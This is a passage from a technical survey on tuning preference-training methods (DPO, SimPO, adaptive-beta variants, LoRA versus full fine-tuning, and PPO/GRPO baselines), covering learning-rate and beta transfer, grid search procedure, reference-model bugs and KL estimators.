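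Copying a configuration from one model to another was no more reliable when the models were closer in size. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best shared configuration for the 1.7B model was almost the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, while the best one for the 0.6B model had a regret of 0.29 at 8B. Configuration rankings could also differ between models of similar size from different families, with a correlation of −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

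Changing the preference data had an even larger effect on the big models. The next table compares the best shared configurations on the Olmo 3 data and on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints.

| Model size | Best on Olmo 3 data | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of Olmo 3 settings on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback settings on Olmo 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
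| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best configuration for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. Run length may be part of the reason, along with the datasets' content. One pass over the Olmo 3 data takes about 2,031 updates, while one pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is roughly 0.002 for both best configurations, so the higher rate on UltraFeedback may make up for the shorter run. Training on both datasets for the same number of updates would separate the effects of content and run length. Under either explanation, a configuration tuned on one dataset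 may not suit another of a different size, because the number of updates usually changes too.

Several of these best configurations are at the edge of the grid. On the Olmo 3 data, the best configuration for all eleven benchmarks used a beta of 0.01 at every size. This was the lowest value tested, so the optimum may be lower. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate tested worked best at every size, which supports the suspicion that Gorbatovski and colleagues did not try high enough learning rates on the same dataset.

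### What other searches found

Low learning rates did best in the 17-algorithm comparison by Spangher and colleagues. Their table of best settings lists 15 algorithms on three tasks, and 30 of the 45 entries use a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest tried, including all three for DPO. None uses $10^{-5}$, the highest. They conclude that small, careful updates work best, but since most of the best settings use the lowest rate tried, even lower rates might have done better.

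Spangher and colleagues' DPO learning rate is 40 times lower than the best chat setting that Mahadik and colleagues found for a model of similar size (1.7B), so model size alone is not enough to predict a good learning rate. Among many differences between the set-ups, Spangher and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarization and dialogue, and their version of DPO collected new preferences during training.

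The published SimPO settings also vary between models. Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral Base, $5\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral Instruct, $6\times10^{-7}$ for Llama 3 Base and $10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 Instruct. They call the learning rate the most critical setting and warn that $10^{-5}$ can produce incoherent or repetitive text. For gamma, they now recommend trying 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 times beta. The gamma-to-beta ratios for their four released models run from 0.12 to 0.8, but none is between 0.25 and 0.4, which is a good reason to search a wider range when tuning SimPO.

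On a narrower task, tuning can change accuracy by a few points. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA to judge legal answers. Accuracy ranged from 70.1% at a beta of 0.01 to 73.7% at 0.1, and raising the learning rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ added 3.2 points. Later runs with three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so differences of this size are probably real. The developers kept the same settings for an enlarged dataset because the training procedure had not changed, but the UltraFeedback results show why that is risky.

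Feng and Yang found that changing beta or the learning rate made little difference to DPO's accuracy in their paraphrase experiment with GPT-2. Betas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave accuracies between 89.69% and 89.75%. But the SFT checkpoint had already reached 89.87%, so none of these betas improved on it. When DPO has almost nothing to add, a sweep can hardly show which settings suit it. Feng and Yang also varied one setting at a time, so their results cannot show how the two interact.

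In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), a higher learning rate made the model change molecules more and improve their properties more often, while a larger beta kept them closer to the originals. When both settings control the same trade-off, one can partly mask a poor value of the other, and a sweep over beta alone will find whichever beta best compensates for the chosen learning rate.

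### Methods that set beta automatically

Some DPO variants adjust beta during training. β-DPO uses one beta for each batch and raises it when the margins in the batch are large. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses a beta for each pair. It estimates how well the model would separate the two responses if training had used a slightly lower or higher beta. If a lower beta would separate them better, the pair gets $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$; if a higher one would, it gets $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. The average of these betas over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step. The estimate reuses outputs that DPO already computes, so it needs no extra pass through the policy or reference model.

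Lee and colleagues point out that β-DPO raises beta for pairs with large margins, while ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small margins, where the model's preference is uncertain. Both have better reported results than DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. If opposite rules both help, part of the gain may come from something other than the rule, such as a better average beta.

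That comparison is inconclusive because Lee and colleagues copied the DPO score from Meng and colleagues, who tried no beta below 0.01. Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the HH-RLHF data, in which they trained both DPO and ε-DPO themselves at the same four starting betas. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps on that dataset, although the four betas ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 and so again left out lower values.

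β-DPO had a modest lead over DPO in an independent test. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons with one trained with DPO. With 224 prompts, the 95% interval is about 51% to 64%, which does not account for variation between seeds.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, instead adjust SimPO's gamma for each pair and leave beta fixed. They argue that beta only rescales the gradient and cannot change where training converges. That is not quite right, because beta also appears inside the sigmoid and so changes the relative weight of the pairs. They acknowledge that their method, RMiPO, needs a beta within a reasonable range.

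RMiPO scored 49.1% on the same Llama 3 benchmark. Liao and colleagues say that they tuned every baseline extensively, but their eight AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO (two for each of four models) are identical to those that Meng and colleagues published. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all eight to the decimal, so the comparison probably uses the old DPO models or their scores. Papers on adaptive methods have thus reused the same DPO baseline.

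None of these methods sets the learning rate, and each adds settings, such as a starting beta and $\varepsilon$. They may still make training less sensitive to a poor starting beta, which a paper can show by plotting scores over a range of starting betas and learning rates. To claim a higher best score, the paper should also compare the method with DPO at the best fixed beta from a full search. A third run should use DPO with beta fixed at the adaptive method's average. If that run scores as well as the adaptive method, the gain came from the average value, not from adapting beta to each pair.

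### A search procedure

Researchers should keep the checkpoint, data, code and number of updates the same throughout the search, and decide beforehand which score they will use to choose the best configuration. For a chat model, this can be the average of several chat benchmarks, each standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the configurations. Researchers can then use static benchmarks to rule out any configuration that damages other abilities. The final comparison should use prompts that were not used for selection.

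A reasonable first grid for full fine-tuning with DPO combines learning rates of $3\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ with betas of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. LoRA usually needs higher learning rates, and other losses need their own ranges of beta. The following scores are invented and illustrate the results of such a grid after 30% of training.

| Beta | Learning rate $3\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
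|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.003 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

Tuning the learning rate and beta one at a time could miss the best configuration in this grid. A researcher who starts from a copied learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ would find that a beta of 0.03 works best. At that beta, $3\times10^{-6}$ is also the best learning rate, so the search would stop at a score of 0.6, while the best score in the joint grid is 1.1.

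The best score is in the bottom row, so the next step is to add a row with a beta of 0.001. If its best score is 0.8, the optimum probably lies near 0.003. If the new row has the best score in the grid, the next step is to add another row with a smaller beta. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models with an online form of DPO and got the best result with the smallest of five betas (0.002). The paper correctly notes that this does not locate the optimum.

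The short runs should follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run and stop early. The 30% results from Mahadik and colleagues come from checkpoints saved during full runs, when the learning rate was still at almost 80% of its peak. They don't cover short runs that lower the learning rate to zero by the 30% mark, and the ranking from such runs may not carry over to full runs.

Stopping much earlier is risky. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of the 1.7B models after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, compared with 0.72 after 30%. Even at 30% the leader may not finish first, so completing the top four configurations is safer than picking one. In the example, 15 short runs use as much compute as 4.5 full ones, and finishing four of them adds 2.8, so the search takes the training compute of 7.3 full runs instead of 15, plus evaluation.

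Automatic search methods can replace the grid when the budget is large enough. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several of them using scores interpolated from their own runs. With compute for about 16 full runs, CQR (conformalized quantile regression), which predicts good configurations from completed ones, slightly but consistently beat random search. With compute for only two full runs, no method consistently beat random search. A grid is usually enough for tuning two hyperparameters, and it also shows whether the configurations next to the best one do well. If they do poorly, the best configuration may have scored highest because of a lucky seed, so it is worth rerunning with another seed before anyone relies on it.

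When the checkpoint, dataset or number of updates changes, the previous best learning rate and beta are only a starting point for tuning. Training with that pair and its eight neighbours on the grid, each for 30% of a full run, takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs and shows whether the best settings have changed.

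## Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and many researchers lack the GPU memory for it because Adam stores extra values for each weight it trains. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. It usually needs a different learning rate, so using a learning rate tuned for full fine-tuning can make LoRA look worse than it is.

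### How LoRA changes a layer

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is $m \times n$, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the change to $W$ can be, and alpha ($\alpha$) scales that change. In a $4096 \times 4096$ layer at rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 parameters each, so LoRA trains 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million trained in full fine-tuning.

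$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model initially matches its starting checkpoint. After training, researchers can add the scaled product to $W$, so the final model is the same size as the original.

LoRA saves less computation than memory, because each training step still passes through the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. In DPO, the fraction is closer to three quarters if the reference model also runs at every step, since that pass takes the same amount of computation with either method. Feng and Yang saw no noticeable reduction in training time when using LoRA with GPT-2.

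### Rank, alpha and the size of an update

Doubling the rank at a fixed alpha leaves the expected first update unchanged. The matrix $BA$ is the sum of $r$ terms, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$. Doubling $r$ halves the multiplier $\alpha/r$, so each term contributes half as much, but there are twice as many terms. Thinking Machines Lab found that early learning curves were almost identical across ranks, and that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

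Some researchers set alpha to $r$ or $2r$, which keeps the multiplier constant, so the first update grows with rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, showed that the best learning rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. The table compares this convention with a fixed alpha, giving update sizes and learning rates relative to those at rank 16.

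| Rank | Multiplier, alpha = 32 | First update | Best learning rate | Multiplier, alpha = $2r$ | First update | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | about 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

At rank 64 with a constant multiplier, the first update is four times as large, but the best learning rate falls only by half. This is because the layer multiplies $A$ and $B$, so once both have changed, the update contains a term proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the rate cuts that term to a quarter.

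Fixing alpha makes it easier to change the rank, but Chen and colleagues found that the range of stable learning rates was narrow with this convention. Training diverged at rates only slightly above the best one.

Changing the learning rate can partly offset a change in alpha. In a high-rank test in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA scored 76.57% on GSM8K with an alpha of 256 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and 76.12% with an alpha of 16 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that a 16-fold smaller alpha needs a learning rate four times higher, which is close to the fivefold increase here. Researchers can therefore fix alpha and search over the learning rate. A sweep over alpha alone, such as the one for DPO in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), is partly a search over the learning rate.

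### LoRA needs its own learning rate

In SFT experiments on 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For short runs of up to roughly 100 updates, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of 15. LoRA learns slowly at first because changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the output while $B$ is close to zero, so a short run needs a higher rate to compensate.

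The tenfold ratio also held in reinforcement learning, but Thinking Machines Lab did not test DPO and could not fully explain it. The ratio also depends on how LoRA is set up. When Chen and colleagues initialized $B$ randomly and $A$ to zero, and used a multiplier of 1, the best learning rate for LoRA matched that of full fine-tuning.

Even with the right ratio, a poor choice of learning rate can hurt LoRA more than it hurts full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two on a prompt-safety classifier, with 15 seeds each and learning rates chosen in advance, $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with a 90% interval of 1.17 to 2.95.

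A sweep then showed that both learning rates were four times too high. This had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the choice of learning rate could explain full fine-tuning's entire lead. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement-learning runs, however, LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

Published learning rates for DPO with LoRA differ by a factor of 200. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) used $5\times10^{-7}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$ with LoRA, a range typical of full fine-tuning. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) followed the rule of using a rate ten times higher for LoRA, with $5\times10^{-7}$ for full fine-tuning and $5\times10^{-6}$ for LoRA. Hugging Face suggests about $10^{-5}$ for adapters.

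Two papers that searched for a learning rate chose higher ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) selected $10^{-4}$ on validation data. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), every method did best on UltraFeedback at $2\times10^{-5}$. This was the highest rate in DPO's grid, so the best rate for DPO may be higher. A reasonable first search for DPO with LoRA would cover $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, with the same betas as for full fine-tuning.

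The batch size may need to change as well. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches increased the loss more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, and that raising the rank did not help. A batch size copied from a full fine-tuning recipe can therefore put LoRA at a disadvantage.

### Which layers to train

Researchers also choose which layers get LoRA matrices. The original LoRA paper recommended adding them only to the attention layers, and some preference studies still follow that advice, including the 2026 label-propagation paper that selected a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. But most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward (MLP) layers.

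Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP layers alone, even with about the same number of trained parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Applying LoRA to both did no better than applying it to the MLP layers alone. The pattern was the same in SFT and reinforcement learning. Applying LoRA to all layers is still a sensible default, since the earlier QLoRA paper found a benefit from training both attention and MLP layers.

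A low-rank LoRA adapter probably has enough capacity for preference datasets. Thinking Machines Lab uses about 1 bit per token as a rough upper limit on how much a model can learn from a dataset, and cites an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter. UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs contain about 37 million response tokens, which puts the limit at roughly 37 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters, enough to store about 88 million bits.

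Experiments with DPO are consistent with this estimate. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models at ranks 16 and 64, with three seeds for each setting, and got roughly the same results at both ranks. It did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning because of memory limits.

### LoRA variants after tuning

Papers on LoRA variants often have the same weakness as papers on DPO variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Some claimed gains were large, such as about 10% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA.

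Lee, Ko and colleagues compared nine LoRA variants with ordinary LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each method. After tuning, the methods' best scores were usually within one or two points of each other. For mathematics with Qwen3 0.6B, all ten were within 0.84 points. On Gemma 3 1B, the largest gap between methods that they report at any rank was 2.15 points, for code at rank 4.

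PiSSA shows how a fixed learning rate can create a gain. It initializes $A$ and $B$ from the largest components of the pretrained weights instead of random values and zeros. The table gives math accuracy for Gemma 3 1B at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 9.1 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| $6.3\times10^{-5}$ | 13.2 | 18.1 | 4.9 |
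| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5 | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
| $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 19.8 | 15.5 | −4.3 |

A paper that used a learning rate of $6.3\times10^{-5}$ for both methods would report a gain of 4.9 points for PiSSA, but the gain is only 0.2 points when each method uses its best learning rate.

Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, since higher curvature calls for smaller steps. On Qwen3 0.6B, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times that of ordinary LoRA, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Curvature and learning rate matched less closely for other variants. LoRA-GA's curvature was up to 100 times higher, but its best rate was only about 18 times lower.

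Some LoRA variants may still have small advantages over ordinary LoRA. PiSSA trailed LoRA at low ranks and slightly led at high ones. LoRA-One, which Lee and colleagues did not test, has a reported gain of about 2% from a full learning-rate sweep. All their experiments used supervised training, so any claim that a variant has an advantage in DPO still needs a comparison with ordinary LoRA at its own best learning rate.

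### Tests on preference training

Few studies directly compare LoRA and full fine-tuning in preference training. The broadest is Li's, which used rank 16 and alpha 32. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | 3B, full | 3B, LoRA | Difference | 7B, full | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | −0.31 | Not run | 76.42 |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | +1.56 | Not run | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0.00 | Not run | 85.82 |

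Li concludes that LoRA had no detectable effect at 3B, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. The full fine-tuning score for DPO is an average of two seeds with a standard deviation of 2.01 points, and the other 3B scores come from one run each. If LoRA runs vary as much, the 95% interval for the DPO difference extends from about 3 points in favour of full fine-tuning to 6 in favour of LoRA. Li also reports only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which is low for LoRA, and the strict rule on answer format lowered all the 3B scores.

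The 3B results don't show whether LoRA contributed to SimPO's first place at 7B. SimPO came last at 3B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so LoRA alone does not put it first. LoRA could still help SimPO in larger models, but Li could not run full fine-tuning at 7B to check. Li considers such an effect unlikely because LoRA made so little difference at 3B.

ModelScope had the opposite experience with SimPO. *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, part of the manual for its ms-swift training library, notes that SimPO with LoRA "performed poorly" and recommends full fine-tuning. The example trains Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer in Chinese at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. ModelScope gives neither scores nor the learning rate for the LoRA runs. If those runs also used $2\times10^{-6}$, the low rate alone might explain the poor performance.

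Full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA in Feng and Yang's paraphrase experiment with GPT-2. After three epochs of SFT, full fine-tuning scored 89.2%, while LoRA scored between 85.2% and 86.3% at ranks 4, 8 and 16. After longer SFT followed by DPO, full fine-tuning scored 90.1% and LoRA 88.5%. Feng and Yang tuned DPO's learning rate and beta on the fully fine-tuned model, which may explain part of the gap after DPO. Each score also comes from a single run, and results from a 124-million-parameter classifier are a poor guide to chat models.

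None of these comparisons tuned LoRA and full fine-tuning equally. A fair test would start both from the same SFT checkpoint, apply LoRA to all layers, and search over learning rate and beta separately for each method, with the same number of configurations.

Researchers who compare two losses can use LoRA for both, but should limit their conclusion to LoRA unless they repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares its LoRA results with earlier findings from full fine-tuning. Where the results disagree, LoRA is only one possible reason, because the models, data and settings also differ.

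### When switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference

Older versions of TRL and PyTorch's `disable_adapter` obtain the reference model by switching off the adapter. If DPO continues training the SFT adapter, the reference model becomes the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint, which distorts the weight of each preference pair from the start.

Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 60 nats and the rejected one by 40. DPO starts with a margin of 0 if the reference is correctly set to the SFT model, but 20 if it is the base model, as if preference training had already separated the pair. At a beta of 0.1, this lowers the pair's sigmoid weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If SFT had instead raised the rejected response by 20 nats more than the chosen one, the margin would start at −20 and the weight would be 0.88. Much of the training would then go toward differences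 left over from SFT, and beta would hold the model close to the base model.

The error affects DPO, IPO and KTO but not SimPO or ORPO, which have no reference model. In a comparison between DPO and SimPO, its effect could therefore be mistaken for an advantage of SimPO.

Hugging Face describes three ways to keep the SFT model as the reference:

| Method | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Load two full copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter | Uses much more memory |
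| Merge the SFT adapter into the base weights, then train a new adapter | Complicated with QLoRA |
| Load the SFT adapter twice under different names and train one copy | Needs memory for a second adapter |

QLoRA saves memory by storing the frozen weights in a compressed format, often with 4 bits per weight. The researcher has to restore these weights to a larger format before merging the adapter into them, so the merged model takes more memory unless the researcher compresses it again.

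If the user doesn't specify a reference model, the current version of TRL uses the model as it was before DPO started. The same script could therefore use the base model as the reference in an older version of TRL and the SFT model in the current one.

PiSSA can cause a similar fault even without an SFT adapter. It starts with a nonzero $BA$, so it subtracts this initial product from the frozen weights to keep the model unchanged. Switching off the adapter leaves these modified weights, which match neither the base model nor the SFT checkpoint.

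To catch these faults, researchers should check the first-step loss of individual pairs, because margins above and below zero can partly cancel in the average. If some pairs differ from the expected value, researchers can compare the reference log-probabilities with those from a separately loaded SFT checkpoint to see whether the reference is wrong.

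## Running reinforcement learning as a baseline

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generate new ones throughout training. At each step they sample responses from the current model, score them with a reward model or an automatic check, and update the weights to favor responses that scored better than expected. A response's advantage measures how much better or worse than expected it scored. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the score, and the advantage is roughly the score minus the prediction. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.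 Both methods divide each token's new probability by its probability at sampling time, and stop raising or lowering the probability further once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

### DPO against PPO

By early 2024, DPO had many of the best results on academic benchmarks, which suggested that it had overtaken PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was partly because PPO had been poorly configured. They started with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn: advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1; larger batches; and a reference model that follows a moving average of the trained weights. The APPS columns give the share of programming problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column gives the share solved within 1,000.

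| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | – |

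On introductory APPS problems, the first PPO configuration scores 16 points below iterative DPO and the last scores 10 points above it, so a weak PPO baseline would have reversed the conclusion. On dialogue, even the first configuration beats iterative DPO, and the three changes make little difference.

The DPO baseline in the code experiments may have been weak too. On CodeContest, Xu and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs. The model then wrote meaningless snippets, and its score fell from 15.2% to 0% on a measure that allows ten submissions per problem. This looks as much like a failed configuration as a limit of the method. PPO's advantage over SFT also depended on model size. With Code Llama 7B, PPO scored 29.4% on introductory APPS problems, while SFT alone scored 30.0%.

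The gap was much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained Tulu 2 13B with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from the models trained on one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

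PPO's results also depend on its reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points.

Spangher and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their 17-algorithm comparison. According to the larger of their two judges, PPO beat the SFT model on 58% of summarization prompts and 59% of dialogue prompts, while DPO won on 69% of each. With 200 prompts, a gap of 10 or 11 points is a little over two standard errors, so PPO probably did do worse than DPO.

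These findings are compatible because the studies used different preference data, tasks and model sizes. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training, whereas Ivison and colleagues used fixed pairs. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, fresh responses raised DPO's reward from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO's 0.718. Spangher and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on summaries and dialogue, while PPO's largest wins came from a 34-billion-parameter model writing code, with test cases as the reward.

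The search ranges also differed. For PPO, Spangher and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and the sampling temperature, but their search did not include any of the three changes that had fixed PPO's poor performance on code. They tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and 2.0 gave the best results on two of three tasks, although text sampled at that temperature is far noisier than a model's ordinary output. Searching over other settings might have helped PPO more.

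Other reinforcement learning methods did reasonably well. GRPO had a win rate of 75% on summarization and 68% on dialogue. REINFORCE with a baseline, a simpler method without PPO's clipping, had a win rate of 69% on both, the same as DPO. A paper that claims to beat reinforcement learning should therefore include at least one of these methods besides PPO.

### The reward and the end of the response

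*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and documents more than 20 choices in the code, several of which concern the end of the response.

A reward model outputs a score at every token, but training makes only the score at the EOS token meaningful. PPO adds that score to the last token's reward and applies a separate KL penalty at every token. In one example, a summary ends with "leave me alone?" and the reward model gives 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". The code finds the EOS token by locating the first padding token and taking the token before it. If the padding and EOS tokens share an ID, the first match is the EOS token itself, so the code selects the question mark and PPO trains on 0.24 without any error message.

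A response that reaches the length limit has no EOS token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed reward of −1, which should teach the model to finish. Whether −1 acts as a penalty depends on the reward model's scale. In their examples, two finished summaries from an SFT model scored −3.4 and −4.0, so early in training an unfinished summary could get a higher reward than a finished one. Researchers can avoid this by scoring a few hundred SFT samples and setting the fixed reward below nearly all of those scores.

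Reward whitening is an optional step that divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation but keeps their mean. Huang and colleagues found that whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. At equal length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the lower win rate came mostly from the judge's preference for longer summaries.

The whitening formula, $(r - \mu)/s + \mu$, may partly explain the shorter output. Suppose a 30-token response has a reward of 4.5 on its last token and 0 on the others, ignoring the KL penalty. The mean $\mu$ is 0.15 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.81, so whitening turns each zero into about −0.04, a small penalty for each of those tokens.

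A high reward does not guarantee a good model. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached higher total rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to leave out the spaces between words. Choosing a PPO baseline by training reward alone could have selected one of these runs.

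### Which KL estimator, and where

Computing the KL penalty exactly requires the whole vocabulary at every position, so most code estimates it from the sampled token alone. With $u = \log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that token, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-u} - 1 + u$$

The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over samples from the model equal the true KL divergence. An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, and training uses the gradient. If the estimator is part of the loss, its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times the following factor.

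| The sampled token is now | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely as under the reference | 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth as likely | 1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |

The correct factor is $u$, which only $k_2$ gives. With $k_1$ the factor is always 1, and because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, the penalty only adds noise. With $k_3$ the factor never exceeds 1, however likely a token becomes, so the penalty is weak when the model settles on a few phrases. It is strong when the model drops tokens that the reference uses.

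Adding $k_1$ to the reward instead of the loss also gives the correct gradient, because the policy gradient multiplies the reward by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives these results for $k_1$ and shows that $k_3$ is biased in either place. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that, in models that generate text by diffusion rather than token by token, putting $k_1$ in the loss made the KL estimate fall sharply below zero while the gradients grew uncontrollably.

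*SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO normally puts the KL estimator $k_3$ in the loss, while the related methods RLOO and REINFORCE++ put $k_1$ in the reward. The paper's printed formulas invert the probability ratio, so copying its $k_1$ into a reward penalty would encourage the model to drift away from the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends putting $k_1$ in the reward and cites studies in which this clearly beat $k_3$ in the loss on tasks unlike the training data.

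*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the gradient of $k_2$ also becomes biased when the samples come from older weights, though usually less than the gradients of the other estimators. Because the estimators penalize drift so differently, a beta tuned for one is only a starting point for tuning beta for another.

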